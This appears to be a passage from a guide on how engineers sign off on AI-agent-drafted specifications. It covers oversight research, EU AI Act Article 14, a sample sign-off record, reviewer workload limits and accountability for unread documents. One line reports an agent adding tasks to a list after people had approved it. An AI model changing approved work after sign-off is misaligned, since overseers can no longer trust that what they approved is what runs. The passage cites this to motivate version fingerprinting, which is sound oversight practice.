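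In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies still make it easier to adopt flawed systems because officials can point to the human in the process. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they rely on that oversight.

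Green was writing about systems such as risk scores in courts, but a company can also cite human review as a safeguard without showing that it works. "A senior engineer approves every threat model" sounds reassuring in a security questionnaire, and the customer may not ask how many she approves in a day. To meet Green's demand for evidence, the company would have to measure which problems she catches before making the claim.

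The best reply is that a named approver has a reason to refuse. Someone who may have to explain an approval later has more cause to read the document, and can tell an impatient author, "I'm not putting my name on this until you've tested two partial refunds." *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) supports part of this. Volunteers used an automated aid in a simulated flight task, and those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias.

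The volunteers could act on what they noticed, and they weren't facing a queue of 30 designs. Accountability probably helps a reviewer who has the time to look and the power to refuse, but it leaves one who has neither to take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. It can also make reviewers too cautious, since they take the blame for a bad approval but seldom for a needless delay. A manager who asks for signatures should also watch for unnecessary refusals.

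### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It applies to high-risk AI systems, including those used to rank job applicants, decide who gets credit, and control the safety of water or electricity supplies. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

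Article 14 doesn't require anyone to sign engineering documents in general, and an agent isn't high-risk merely because it drafts specifications. If the ticket service built a system to rank job applicants, Article 14 would govern how people oversee the ranking, but not how closely a senior engineer reads the agent's design for the system. The Act separately requires technical documentation for such systems.

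The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates, which The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

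The article offers a useful test for a sign-off even where it doesn't apply. If the approver can't understand the document, disregard the agent's recommendation or stop the work, the signature isn't oversight in the sense used in European law.

### A sign-off record

A team can prevent much of the confusion by asking signers to write down what they did. The example below is one such note for the payment retry specification, written after the author corrected the double charge.

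| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Payment retry specification, version 4, 9 pages. An agent drafted it. |
| What I approve | The checkout may repeat an unanswered charge up to three times with the same reference number. It keeps the order pending until it knows the result. |
| Parts read | Pages 1 to 6, including every rule, assumption and acceptance test. I spent 70 minutes on them. |
| Parts not read | Pages 7 to 9, on log formats and the staff dashboard. I do not approve these. |
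| Checks relied on | I read the payment company's guide on reference numbers. Our test engineer ran 200 orders against a simulated company that loses answers, and no order was charged twice. I saw the results but did not repeat the test. |
| Known doubts | The guide does not say how long the company remembers a reference number. A retry after that time could charge the customer again. The author will get an answer in writing before launch. |
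| Authority to refuse | I can send this back without anyone's permission. Only the head of engineering can overrule me, and she must sign under her own name. |
| Answerable | I answer for the decision above. The author answers for the pages I did not read. |

The entry for parts not read may be the most useful, because an ordinary approval doesn't record which parts the reviewer left unread. If the dashboard later shows customers' card details to clerks, the team will know that no senior reviewer looked at those pages, and can ask whether someone should have instead of assuming that a reviewer missed the problem.

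Each doubt needs a deadline and a person responsible for resolving it. Otherwise a cautious signer could list 20 vague worries and approve anyway, which would protect only the signer. If a doubt could cost customers money, as this one could, the team should block the launch until someone resolves it.

The sign-off record has to refer to one exact version of the document. In the workflow that Abdo and Brom studied, an agent added tasks to a list after they had approved it. A program can compute a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any character changes, and cancel the approval when the fingerprint no longer matches. If the only change is a corrected spelling mistake, the signer can check the difference and approve the new version in a few seconds.

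People can end up filling in records without thinking, and an agent could write a convincing one in seconds. North Carolina requires engineers to be able to answer questions about their decisions, which suggests a quick monthly check in which a colleague picks a record and asks the signer to explain one entry, such as why the order stays pending. A signer who can't explain it may have approved something they didn't understand.

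### How much one person may sign

The senior engineer at the ticket service has 8 hours a week for review. If a full review takes two hours and the record another 10 minutes, she can sign three a week, with an hour and a half left for shorter reviews. At that rate, the team with 20 full reviews a week needs seven signers. The record of a short review should be only a line or two, since spending 10 minutes on the record for each of the 50 short reviews would take more than 8 hours.

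The limit should be in hours, because a limit on the number of signatures would encourage authors to combine documents. The team should set it by timing its own reviews, and lower it for someone who also has an urgent project or has just returned from a night on call. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers the approval model broken because people are inconsistent. Local news coverage of one engineer's opinion is weak evidence, but it agrees with the research on attention and is a reason to spread signing over several days.

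The limit matters only if it still applies when a fourth document arrives. That document can wait or go to another qualified signer who has time. If it can't wait, a manager may decide to go ahead without a full review, but the manager should sign that decision. The record would read "released without full review because the opening night is on Friday", with the manager's name. This makes the person who made the choice responsible for it, and it may also lead the manager to reconsider the deadline.

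### Who signs for work that no person read

Triage deliberately leaves some documents unread. In the earlier example, 27 documents a week passed without anyone opening them. Nobody can honestly sign "I read this" for these, and the tool should not attach a reviewer's name to them by default. It could display "passed unread under rule 3" instead.

Someone can still answer for the rule. At the ticket service, the head of engineering could sign a statement like this one every three months:

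> Documents that meet none of our five risk criteria and change nothing that users or other systems rely on may pass unread. Auditors read 300 of them this quarter and found no serious defects, so the true rate of serious defects is probably below 1%. At that rate, up to 14 seriously defective documents could pass in a year. I accept this risk until 31 March. I will suspend the rule if an audit finds a serious defect.

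The signer doesn't need to know what each document says, but must understand the criteria and the audit and have the authority to suspend the rule. Similarly, when contributors automate changes to many packages, Debian's resolution requires a person to oversee the process and remain accountable for what it does and produces. Each document's author remains responsible for having asked the agent to write it and for answering the risk questions truthfully.

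This arrangement doesn't suit everything. OWASP tells teams not to deploy AI-generated code that no person has reviewed and approved, so a team that has promised customers to follow that guidance can't approve code this way. Even Meta still has people review code covered by US financial reporting law. If a law or contract requires a named reader, approving the rule is not enough and the document needs a full review. A company that has stopped reading its code, as StrongDM's AI team has, could ask someone to sign for the scenarios its agents must pass, but that person would need to read them first.

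If the head of engineering isn't willing to sign the statement, the 27 documents should go back into the review queue.
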